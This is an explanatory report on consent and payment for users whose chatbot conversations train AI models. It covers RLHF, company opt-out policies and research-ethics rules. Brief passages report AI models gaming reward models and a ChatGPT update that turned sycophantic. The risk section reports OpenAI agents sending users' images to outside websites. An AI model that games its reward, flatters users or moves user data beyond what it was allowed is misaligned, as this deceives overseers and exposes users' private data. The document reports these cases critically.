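# Consent and compensation for users whose conversations train AI models

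## How a conversation becomes training data

Companies that run AI chatbots train later versions of their models on many of their users' conversations, and they generally pay the users nothing. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out. Anthropic says in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 that it trained the model on user interactions.

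People disagree about what companies owe users whose conversations train AI models. Some think it is enough to notify users and let them refuse. Others want companies to ask permission first, as researchers ask the people they study. Some propose paying users, on the view that producing useful data is work, and others propose letting users bargain or decide as a group. How strong each position looks depends a good deal on what users hand over, which depends on how companies train chatbots.

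In this report, a user is someone who uses a released AI product for their own purposes, and an annotator is someone paid to write, rank or label training examples.

### The stages of training

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence in which a woman, instead of turning left, turns in a direction the model must predict. Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Training on a great deal of text improves them by adjusting the model's weights, the large sets of numbers that determine its output.

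This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on alignment data, which consists of examples and judgements that show how people want it to behave. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a method for doing this, and later accounts from OpenAI and Meta describe broadly similar ones.

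Developers start by training the model to imitate example answers. An annotator receives a prompt, the text a person types to the model, and writes the answer a good assistant would give. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Users supply a prompt with every message they send. They supply example answers less often, but a user who fixes a bad answer has in effect written a good one.

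Next, the model generates several answers to one prompt, and an annotator ranks them from best to worst. These rankings are called preference data. Users also produce preference data when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side and asks which is better.

Annotators cannot rank every answer generated in the final step, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be high when annotators would have approved of the answer. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot model answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This tends to produce answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes, so Ouyang and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting too far from the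 model that had learned from the example answers.

That last step requires prompts but no human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. A user who never rates a response can therefore still supply data that the training needs.

Meta has another way to use an unrated message. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers take a real user's message, have a model generate several new answers to it, and score them with the reward model. If the best answer scores high enough, they add it to the next set of example answers.

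### What one user supplies

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a short letter to her landlord. She explains that the boiler has been out for nine days and her daughter has asthma. The chatbot offers two drafts and she picks the second, which is firmer. She points out that it leaves out the date she first reported the fault, 3 November. The new version has the date but runs to a full page, so she asks again, in different words, for something short. The third version is fine. She presses thumbs-up, pastes the letter into an email and softens the last line before sending it.

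| What she does | What it yields | How an annotator produces the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the letter | A prompt | Writes a prompt to order |
| Picks the second draft | A preference between two answers | Ranks several answers |
| Points out the missing date | A criticism with its correction | Rewrites the faulty answer |
| Asks again for a short letter | A sign that the last answer failed | Marks the answer as ignoring an instruction |
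| Presses thumbs-up | A rating of one answer | Scores the answer on a scale |
| Softens the last line | A finished answer, if the company can see it | Writes an example answer |

Choosing between drafts and clicking thumbs-up are explicit signals because the user knows she is giving an opinion, whatever she thinks happens to it afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can feed directly into reinforcement learning. In April 2025, the company added them as an extra reward signal in an update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's account describes side-by-side choices only as a way to test candidate models before release, but records of those choices can also train a reward model.

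Her other reactions are implicit feedback. She was trying to get a letter, but her reactions also provided evidence of how well the chatbot performed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme with one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, says that something is wrong, says what is wrong and how to fix it, or asks for information missing from the answer. Her remark about the date is a correction, and her second request for brevity is a rephrasing.

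Estimates of how often users give feedback in their follow-up messages differ widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, including 34 from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. In 30 of those 34, the user's second message contained feedback. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection. It classed about 82% as expressing no explicit feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues' small sample may explain some of the gap, but the different definitions of feedback probably explain more. Liu and colleagues count a request to add a missing detail as feedback, while Peng and colleagues could class it as a neutral follow-up question. Both studies found that users rarely give praise.

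Although feedback signals in conversations are sparse, Peng and colleagues gathered enough to train a reward model without any annotator comparing two answers. They sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the ambiguous middle, which left about 186,000 rated answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a related method that trains the chatbot on users' long-term conversation histories and on the feedback they write unprompted.

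Edits carry more information than ratings because they show the right answer as well as that the first one was wrong. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from the edits of programmers at Tencent Cloud, without needing a rating button. The tool suggests code to go between the lines before and after the cursor, and the programmer may accept the suggestion, alter it or type something else. The system tracks that spot until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding lines, then treats the code there as the answer the model should have given. Another language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion. After the model was trained on this data, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

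The woman's softened last line would be useful in the same way, but she made the change in her email program, so the chatbot company never sees it unless it also runs that program. As AI tools move into the programs where people write and code, the companies that make these tools can collect more of these edits.

Companies can also learn from what users do without typing an opinion. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of an answer, and whether they would react with a heart or a thumb. They ended up using only two of these predictions, continuing and thumbs-up, to select training examples. Annotators' rankings remained the main source of reward, because the developers could control the quality of those rankings.

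### How one choice enters the reward model

The choice between two drafts has a standard mathematical treatment. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_w$ the draft that the woman picked and $y_l$ the one she passed over. The reward model, whose weights are $\theta$, gives each draft a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. Developers convert the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would pick $y_w$:

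$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead for $y_w$ gives a probability near 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the choice:

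$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model initially gives the first draft 1.5 and the second, which she picked, 1.0. From the difference of −0.5, the model puts the probability of her choice at about 0.38, which gives a loss of about 0.97. To reduce the loss, training pushes the second draft's score up and the first draft's down, each with a strength of one minus the probability, here 0.62. The model changes more when it considered the user's choice unlikely. If the second draft had already been two points ahead, the probability would have been 0.88, the loss 0.13 and the push only 0.12.

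Developers average this loss over many pairs, so a single user's influence is tiny. Annotators produce pairs faster. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and divided the loss by the number of pairs so that long rankings would not dominate. The woman's choice gives one pair, but it otherwise enters the formula the same way as an annotator's, because no term depends on who made the choice or whether they were paid.

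A thumbs-up needs a different formula because it concerns one answer and there is no rejected alternative. Nie and colleagues train a separate model $u_\theta(x,y)$ to predict whether the reaction occurs, with $s=1$ if it does and $s=0$ if it does not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}} = -\big[s\log\sigma(u_\theta(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u_\theta(x,y)))\big]$$

Her thumbs-up sets $s$ to 1, and training raises the predicted chance of a thumbs-up for that letter and similar answers. Conversations from users who give no feedback are also used, since training requires examples of answers that drew no reaction.

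### From the chat window to the training run

Meta's chat products generate far more text than the developers can use, so they select only some of it for training. Nie and colleagues first filter the logs for privacy and safety, then remove messages that closely resemble one another. Next, they adjust the mix so that opening exchanges make up at least 10% of the sample and no single AI character accounts for more than 3%. They also monitor the balance of languages and regions, and favour prompts on which the current model does poorly, since those leave the most room for improvement.

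At this point, companies try to detach the conversation from the person, a step called de-identification. Anthropic cuts the link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI (2025) describes a similar separation from the account and a tool, Privacy Filter, that masks names, phone numbers and email addresses while keeping the useful context. In the landlord's case, that context is a broken boiler, a child with asthma and a quarrel over repairs. A filter can remove the family's name and leave all these details in place, and it more or less has to keep them for the letter to be useful as a training example.

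People may then read the conversation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers see some conversations with the Gemini chatbot, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms. OpenAI sends selected content to service providers for annotation, and it lets a limited number of staff and contractors read chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. At Meta, annotators read the conversation history, rank alternative replies and rewrite the bad ones. A single training example may therefore contain work by both the user and an annotator.

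AI companies can store chats for years. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them. De-identifying a chat helps protect the user's identity, but it can also leave the user unable to delete the chat.

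Rating one answer can let a company use the whole conversation. If the woman had opted out of training and then pressed thumbs-up, OpenAI could still train on the entire conversation, including the mention of asthma. When a user rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years (*Is my data used for model training?*).

Finally, the selected text goes into one or more training steps and changes the model's weights. If a user later withdraws permission, Anthropic leaves their data out of future training, but it stays in runs already under way and in models that have finished training. The company releases the new model, people talk to it, and the cycle starts again. Meta went through 15 versions of its character models in this way, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

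### The InstructGPT precedent

The modern arrangement goes back to InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They started with GPT-3, which could do many things if a customer phrased the prompt cleverly but did not reliably follow plain instructions. Customers had learned not to write plain instructions, so there were too few to train on, and annotators wrote the first batch.

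OpenAI then put an early version on the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models, and collected what they typed. It told customers in a recurring notice that it could use their data for further training. The researchers left out data from customers who had built the models into their own products. They took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, and they tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Human annotators removed personal information from the data, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), so they had to read it first.

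OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write example answers and rank alternatives. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model, even though InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI said at the time that its annotators "directly produce the data" and that customers influenced it. That description was fair when customers wrote the prompts and contractors judged the answers, but it fits less well now that companies also train on users' ratings, and researchers train on users' complaints and edits.

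### Annotator and user

OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, then received training and written instructions for each task. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and they were told to skip prompts that were too unclear. They knew their output would train a model and had agreed to produce it for money. An annotator who no longer likes the terms can stop, but loses the income.

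The woman with the broken boiler agreed to much less. She may have accepted terms of service and left a setting as she found it, but nobody gave her a task, and her correction about the date was part of getting her letter. She can't easily withhold such corrections and still use the chatbot, because telling it what it got wrong is part of using it. She can stop contributing training data only by finding the relevant setting, using a temporary chat where the product has one, or not using the chatbot.

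She also knows things that the annotator does not. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had not written the prompts and could misread what the customer wanted. An annotator can judge whether a letter to a landlord reads well, but the woman knows whether it fits this landlord and will eventually know whether he fixed the boiler. Her knowledge makes her reaction useful, but it also means the conversation contains details of her life that an annotator inventing a prompt would never have to disclose.

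Some people fall between the two descriptions. The WildChat contributors were users, but they received free access in return for their logs, which is a kind of payment. The Tencent programmers repaired the model's suggestions at work, presumably on a salary, but their job was to write code, and the training data was a by-product.

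## Training by default with an opt-out

Most of the big chatbot companies train on users' personal conversations unless the user opts out. Under an opt-in rule, a company could train only on the conversations of users who had agreed. Users can say yes or no under either rule, so the practical difference is what happens to people who do nothing.

### The settings in 2026

The table below covers personal accounts on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT settings come mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Claude settings come from Anthropic's help pages, including *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The Gemini settings come from Google (2026), Google's *Gemini* and a copy of Google's privacy notice archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

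| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings as of | November–December 2026 | May–August 2026 | May–July 2026 |
| Trains by default on | Free, Plus and Pro accounts | Free, Pro and Max accounts | Chats of users who have Keep Activity on |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off the model improvement setting | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| What the company may use anyway | Conversations the user rates; Trusted Access sessions | Conversations the user rates; chats flagged for safety review | Feedback; anonymised data made from chats |
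| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years in training pipelines; deleted chats go within 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it; reviewed chats up to three years |
| Who may read chats to improve models | A limited number of staff and contractors | A small number of staff who work on training | Human reviewers |

Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Elon Musk's Grok also use conversations for training by default, according to Begeek's French guide to chatbot settings, *Données personnelles* (September 2026). Meta's rules differ by country, and users in the European Union can object.

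By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on content from business and developer accounts. OpenAI trains on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces only if the organisation chooses to share it. The same applies to its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Anthropic has a similar rule for its API, its government product and Claude for Work.

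Opting out has different effects at each company. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations, while Anthropic promises to exclude earlier ones from future training as well. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their chat history, but Google ties training to saving chats, so Gemini users who opt out also stop future chats from appearing in their saved activity. According to Google (2025), it still kept those chats for up to 72 hours to run the service and process feedback.

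Users may have to opt out more than once. OpenAI has a separate control for voice conversations and another for the wider project files that Codex, its programming tool, can access. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to opt out in each browser.

Companies may still use some conversations after a user opts out. Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models that detect misuse. OpenAI may train on some sessions in its Trusted Access programs for sensitive work, such as cybersecurity, to strengthen its safeguards, even if the user has opted out. Google's activity settings do not apply to the anonymised data it makes from chats to improve its services.

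### The feedback button

An ordinary user is more likely to run into the exception for feedback. Rating one ChatGPT answer lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's privacy policy, in an extract ConductAtlas archived in May 2026, makes a similar exception for material that users report through its feedback tools. Google promises not to train on the chats of people who turn off Keep Activity, but it also excludes feedback from that promise.

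Anthropic may also train on a conversation from its commercial products if someone submits feedback on it, so an employee who does so may allow training on a chat that the business default would have excluded.

A reward model learns nothing from a thumbs-down without the conversation that led to the rated answer. That justifies using the conversation up to that answer, but not what the user typed afterwards. OpenAI already has a narrower design in the Playground, its test page for developers, where a person who clicks thumbs-down can choose to share the conversation "up to that point".

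Companies treat submitting a rating as a fresh act of consent. In its July 2025 help page *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, Anthropic described it as giving "explicit permission". Anthropic does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations, and it leaves out the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied them into the chat.

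Whether clicking a feedback button amounts to permission to train on a conversation depends on what the user thinks they are doing. Someone who presses thumbs-down usually means that the answer was bad. If they have also turned training off, they have already refused permission. To be sure, a company could ask again when they click and use the conversation only if they agree.

### What six companies' policies allowed

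*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates they together hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from the sign-up process, the chat window and the settings. This gave them 28 documents, including FAQs. They labelled the relevant passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and added categories for practices that existing laws do not cover, such as the use of chats as training data. A second researcher checked each person's labels.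 They did not use language models to label the passages because the models make things up.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Opt-out | Storage | Teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Nova | Apparently, from a notice in the app | Not specified | Indefinite | Probably used |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, after its 2025 change | Yes | Five years, or 30 days after an opt-out | No accounts for under-18s |
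| Google, Gemini | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default | Used if the teenager opts in |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit | Probably used |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes | Yes | Not indefinite | Not used |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Indefinite for some chats | Probably used |

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they train on conversations, and Meta's researchers have published an account of how they do it. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the Nova app that Amazon might review and keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. In many of the policies, the company says only that it "may" use chats. King and colleagues generally took this to mean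 that the company does use them, but it could be reserving the right without using it.

In a yes-or-no classification, the researchers marked only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but they also reported that every company seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

King and colleagues counted four companies that appeared to train on children's chats, but only Google said that it did, and only for users aged 13 to 18 who opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because these companies accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating them differently. They also contradicted themselves about Amazon, which accepted teenagers according to their text but not according to their summary table. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may now control whether OpenAI can train on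 the teenager's conversations.

A less disputable finding is that, in nearly every case, companies left some practices out of the main privacy policy and disclosed them in a secondary document. For OpenAI alone, the researchers had to read six documents. Even the researchers found it hard to piece the rules together, and they thought it might be practically impossible for consumers.

### Anthropic's change of default

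Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that did not train on users' chats by default. It trained on chats from Free, Pro or Max accounts only if a user submitted feedback or its systems flagged the conversation for safety review.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that new users would make a choice about training when they signed up and existing users would see a pop-up. It first set the change for 28 September, then moved it to 8 October (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). After that date, existing users had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude. The rule applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed.

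Anthropic also extended how long it stores chats from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. It said the longer period would support model development and safety work. Users who refused would stay on the 30-day limit. Anthropic still listed that limit in October 2025, but by July 2026 it promised on its storage page to delete chats within 30 days only if the user had deleted them.

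Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Which description is more accurate depends partly on the pop-up's design. A report from The Verge, reposted as techyes' *Anthropic user data consumers ai models training privacy*, describes a large black "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print below it, a training switch already set to "On".

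A user who pressed the large button without touching the switch agreed to the new terms and allowed Anthropic to train on their chats. The screen appeared in front of everyone, so it gave better notice than a setting users have to look for. It was still an opt-out, because users had to act to refuse. Anthropic could have left the switch without a preset position and made each user pick one. Since it already required a selection, this would have added one tap.

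### The case for training by default

One defence of training by default treats it as an exchange. Every answer costs the company money, and many users pay nothing. They can give their conversations in return, which takes no extra work because they would have typed the same messages anyway. Some other ways of funding free use, such as advertising, also have drawbacks. OpenAI shows ads to some ChatGPT users, while Anthropic tells users that Claude is ad-free and that it does not sell their data.

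Default training isn't strictly an exchange, because users can keep the service without contributing their data. A free user of ChatGPT, for example, can switch training off and keep both access and chat history. WildChat's contributors, by contrast, traded their logs for free access. Default training is closer to a suggested donation that the company collects unless the user objects. This is gentler than a trade for people who know about the setting. But the supply of training data then depends on most users not opting out, and so partly on how many never notice the setting.

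A second defence of training by default is that it improves AI models for everyone. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", and Anthropic said that its new policy would lead to "better models for all users". Microsoft argued in its policies that more diverse conversations would help Copilot serve different languages and regions. Microsoft's argument depends partly on who would drop out under an opt-in rule, which is discussed in a later section.

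The reasoning here is the economist's argument about public goods. In an example with invented figures, one user's conversations improve ChatGPT by a millionth of a cent for each of its users, and sharing them bothers her as much as losing five cents. She has no selfish reason to share, but across the 700 million users ChatGPT had in August 2025, the improvement would be worth seven dollars. If everyone decides this way, nobody shares and everyone ends up with a worse chatbot. A default of sharing avoids this without forcing anybody to share. The argument fails if the real benefit is much smaller or the discomfort much larger.

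King and colleagues object to how companies make this appeal. They think companies use wording such as "for everyone" to make users feel guilty about refusing, and that it passes off the company's interest as the public's. The companies also sell the improved models, so they get part of the benefit. That weakens the comparison with a public good such as clean air, although users of the free version still benefit from a better model.

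The third argument for training by default is safety. Anthropic said that consumers' chats would make its systems better at detecting harmful content and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Such improvements need real examples, because staff asked to imagine scams and abuse will miss methods that actual scammers use. People who misuse a chatbot are also unlikely to volunteer their logs.

The safety argument is a good one for using suspicious conversations, but companies already make exceptions for those. Even before August 2025, when Anthropic did not train on chats by default, it could train its safety systems on flagged ones. Flagged chats also include false alarms, which a detector needs to train on to learn to stop making them. Some ordinary conversations would help too, because they may include misuse the detector failed to flag. But a company that wanted ordinary chats only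 for this purpose could restrict their use to safety, and Anthropic's new rule also covers training Claude in coding, analysis and reasoning.

### How small is the risk?

Defenders also argue that the risk to any one person is small once a company has de-identified the chat. Anthropic adds that models learn general patterns and "do not store text like a database". That description is roughly right, but King and colleagues cite research showing that models sometimes memorise and repeat personal data.

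In September 2026 users' data leaked by another route. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites. OpenAI found 53 cases of images uploaded to ChatGPT ending up on image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The images came from users who had not opted out of training. OpenAI worked with the hosting sites to take most of them down and was still trying to remove the rest.

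Fifty-three images is a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the incident fits the claim that the average risk is low. OpenAI said its investigation could take months, so the number may grow. But the incident undermines the idea that de-identification removes the risk, because a photograph can identify someone without a name attached. The agents could reach the images because OpenAI held them in systems used for training and testing, so the leak did not depend on a model memorising anything.

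People who review chats can also learn who wrote them. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors working on Meta's chatbot. The contractors said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all advise users to be careful about what they type, and Anthropic's examples include health records and financial details. The advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk is small, and a person who wants help with a medical letter can't easily follow it.

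The last part of the defence is that users who dislike these risks are free to leave. They can also stay and refuse training, or use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. King and colleagues list services with stricter rules, such as Apple, which does not train its AI on user data, and Proton, which keeps no logs of chats. Users can also download a model whose weights are public and run it on their own computer. After Anthropic's change, however, none of the six big companies still offered consumers an opt-in default. For most people, the option that matters is therefore to refuse training and stay, which they can do only if they know about the setting.

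### Subscribers and businesses

Consumers who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, or for Claude Pro or Max, are still included in training by default. This makes the default hard to justify as an exchange of conversations for a free service.

The better defense of training on subscribers' conversations by default is that subscribers benefit from improved models as much as free users do. Their conversations may also be unusually useful if they bring harder tasks to the chatbot. A defender could instead argue that subscriptions cover only part of the cost of the service and that the data keeps them cheaper. That may be true, but a subscriber who refuses training pays the same price for a plan as one who allows it.

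The exemption for business customers also weakens the argument that training by default stops people from benefiting without contributing. A firm that buys ChatGPT Enterprise benefits from whatever consumers' conversations do for the models, but contributes none of its own unless it opts in. Yet business customers are the ones best able to contribute. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system that gives paying customers privacy by default. More precisely, it gives business accounts that privacy, since Plus, Pro, Max and other personal subscribers also pay but don't get it.

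Companies have reasons to treat business customers differently from consumers. A business holds trade secrets and information about its own customers, and an employee who types these into a chatbot may have no authority to share them. The legal relationship also differs. Anthropic acts as a "data processor" for its commercial customers, which means it handles personal data on their behalf, for purposes they decide. With consumers, Anthropic makes more of those decisions itself.

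These reasons do not separate the two groups as sharply as the defaults do. The woman who asked for a letter to her landlord also typed in other people's information, including her daughter's asthma. She had no more authority to give away the landlord's details than an employee has to give away a client's. People also do office work on personal accounts. A large business, unlike her, can take a valuable contract elsewhere, which probably explains much of the difference in defaults.

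The business default also shows that companies can sell products profitably without training on every customer's data. Until 2025, Anthropic had an opt-in policy for Claude's consumer users too, so a company can build a leading chatbot that way. A defender of the opt-out default can reply that Anthropic then dropped this policy, presumably because the data was valuable. Anthropic said in its announcement that the data would help Claude with coding, analysis and reasoning, but did not estimate how much.

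King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for training on chats, which would give consumers the default that businesses already have.

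## Asking first, as in research on people

Even under an opt-in rule, people can say yes without knowing what they are agreeing to. A stricter standard would require informed consent from chatbot users, as medical and psychological studies do. Informed consent means that a person agrees freely, after understanding what the researchers will do and what the risks are. For example, a scientist who wants to study patients' private letters usually has to explain the study to each patient and get their agreement first.

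### From Nuremberg to Belmont

After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. *The Nuremberg Code*, a list of ten standards from the trial, begins by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The person must be free from force, fraud and pressure, and must know the experiment's nature, length, purpose, methods and dangers. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for making sure these conditions are met and can't delegate that responsibility.

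Training a chatbot is nothing like those experiments, but later rules for much milder research also kept consent at the centre. In 1979, a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission based research ethics on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefit and risk. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

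Consent follows from the first principle, and the commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers are partly responsible for making sure that people understand what they are told. A company that followed this rule would have to find out whether users had understood its training notice, because a click to accept the notice would not be enough.

The commission also asked how much researchers should tell people. It suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows they don't need the study for their own care and is deciding whether to help. That standard fits chatbot users well. The woman with the broken boiler gets her letter whether or not the company trains on it, so if she agrees to training, she is volunteering.

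Even when everyone consents, research can be unjust if some people bear its burdens and mainly others get the benefits. The commission noted that in the nineteenth century, poor hospital patients served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. A far milder version of this problem arises with chatbots, because companies train on consumers' chats by default and sell the improved models to businesses whose own chats they leave out.

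### What American researchers must do

The Common Rule turns these principles into regulation. Its current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. An institutional review board usually has to approve a covered study before it begins. The board has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution.

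Researchers must then get consent in language the subject can understand and give the subject enough time to think it over. They must put the key information first, including reasons someone might not want to take part. They must cover nine basic elements, among them the study's purpose, its risks and benefits, and the right to refuse or stop without penalty. To store identifiable information and reuse it later, researchers may instead seek broad consent, which covers types of research rather than one study.

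A board can waive consent under five conditions:

- The research carries no more than minimal risk, meaning about the level of everyday life.
- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without the identifying details.
- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- The subjects get further information afterwards where appropriate.

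A chatbot company would probably fail the second condition. In 2025 Anthropic asked its existing consumer users to choose whether their chats could be used for training, so asking is practicable. A company that asked might get less data, but the rule makes no exception just because few people agree.

A board also can't waive consent for someone who was asked for broad consent and refused. Chatbot users who opt out have weaker protection, since at OpenAI, rating a single answer can override the opt-out for that conversation.

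### Why the rule misses most training

Commercial training falls outside the Common Rule for several reasons, and for most companies the first is enough. The rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it. A company that trains a chatbot with its own money normally meets neither condition.

Even if the regulation covered a company, the company's work would still have to count as research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Training is systematic, but its usual purpose is a better product. The Belmont commission gave theories, principles and statements of relationships as examples of such knowledge, and a file of model weights is none of these. Publishing can change whether the work counts as research. Ouyang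 and colleagues used customers' prompts to build InstructGPT and then published how the method worked. That looks like generalizable knowledge, even though the customers typed the same prompts they would have typed anyway.

The work must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person the researcher gets information about by interacting with or intervening on them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Private information includes what people provide for a specific purpose and reasonably expect to stay out of public view. A chat about a landlord fits that description, but once the company removes names and account details, it can argue that the chat no longer identifies anyone.

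Even a university could train on de-identified chats without asking the people who wrote them. The rule exempts secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose, if the researcher records the information without identifiers, never contacts the people and does not try to re-identify them. People who want consent for training on de-identified chats are therefore asking for more than American rules require of academic scientists. Their best reply is that removing names from a chat often fails to hide who wrote it, in which case the exemption would not apply.

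Asking users to choose between two drafts is harder to exempt because the company is collecting new data rather than reusing old records. The company also changes what the user sees to learn from the reaction, which resembles what the regulation calls an intervention.

### Data from a person and data about a person

AI researchers have already argued over how the word "about" applies to paid annotators. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) cite a count in which 703 papers at leading language-technology conferences used crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks), and only 14 of those papers mentioned approval or exemption by a review board.

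Kaushik and colleagues separate data about a worker from data that only comes from one. In one study they discuss, workers wrote truths and lies, and were human subjects because the researchers analysed how their lying varied with age and gender. Workers who label the nouns and verbs in a text are not human subjects, because the research is about language.

They argue that researchers who sometimes label data themselves and workers hired to do the same task must either all be research subjects or all be part of the team. Researchers who label nouns are plainly not experimenting on themselves. And if producing information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one. They conclude that annotators belong to the team and that employment rules should protect them.

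By this argument, the woman who picked the firmer of the two letters to the landlord was working for the research team, because a researcher could have made the same comparison. Yet she didn't know the team existed, and she has no protection as either a research subject or a worker. One remedy, discussed in the next section, is to treat her as a worker and pay her.

The symmetry also doesn't hold for the rest of her conversation, because no researcher could have described her boiler and her daughter's asthma for her. That information is about her family, whatever the company uses it for. Some companies also study users more directly. Nie and colleagues' models at Meta predicted whether a person would keep chatting, which is a fact about the person as well as the answer. A chat log therefore contains both kinds of data, and a rule for annotators can't cover all of it.

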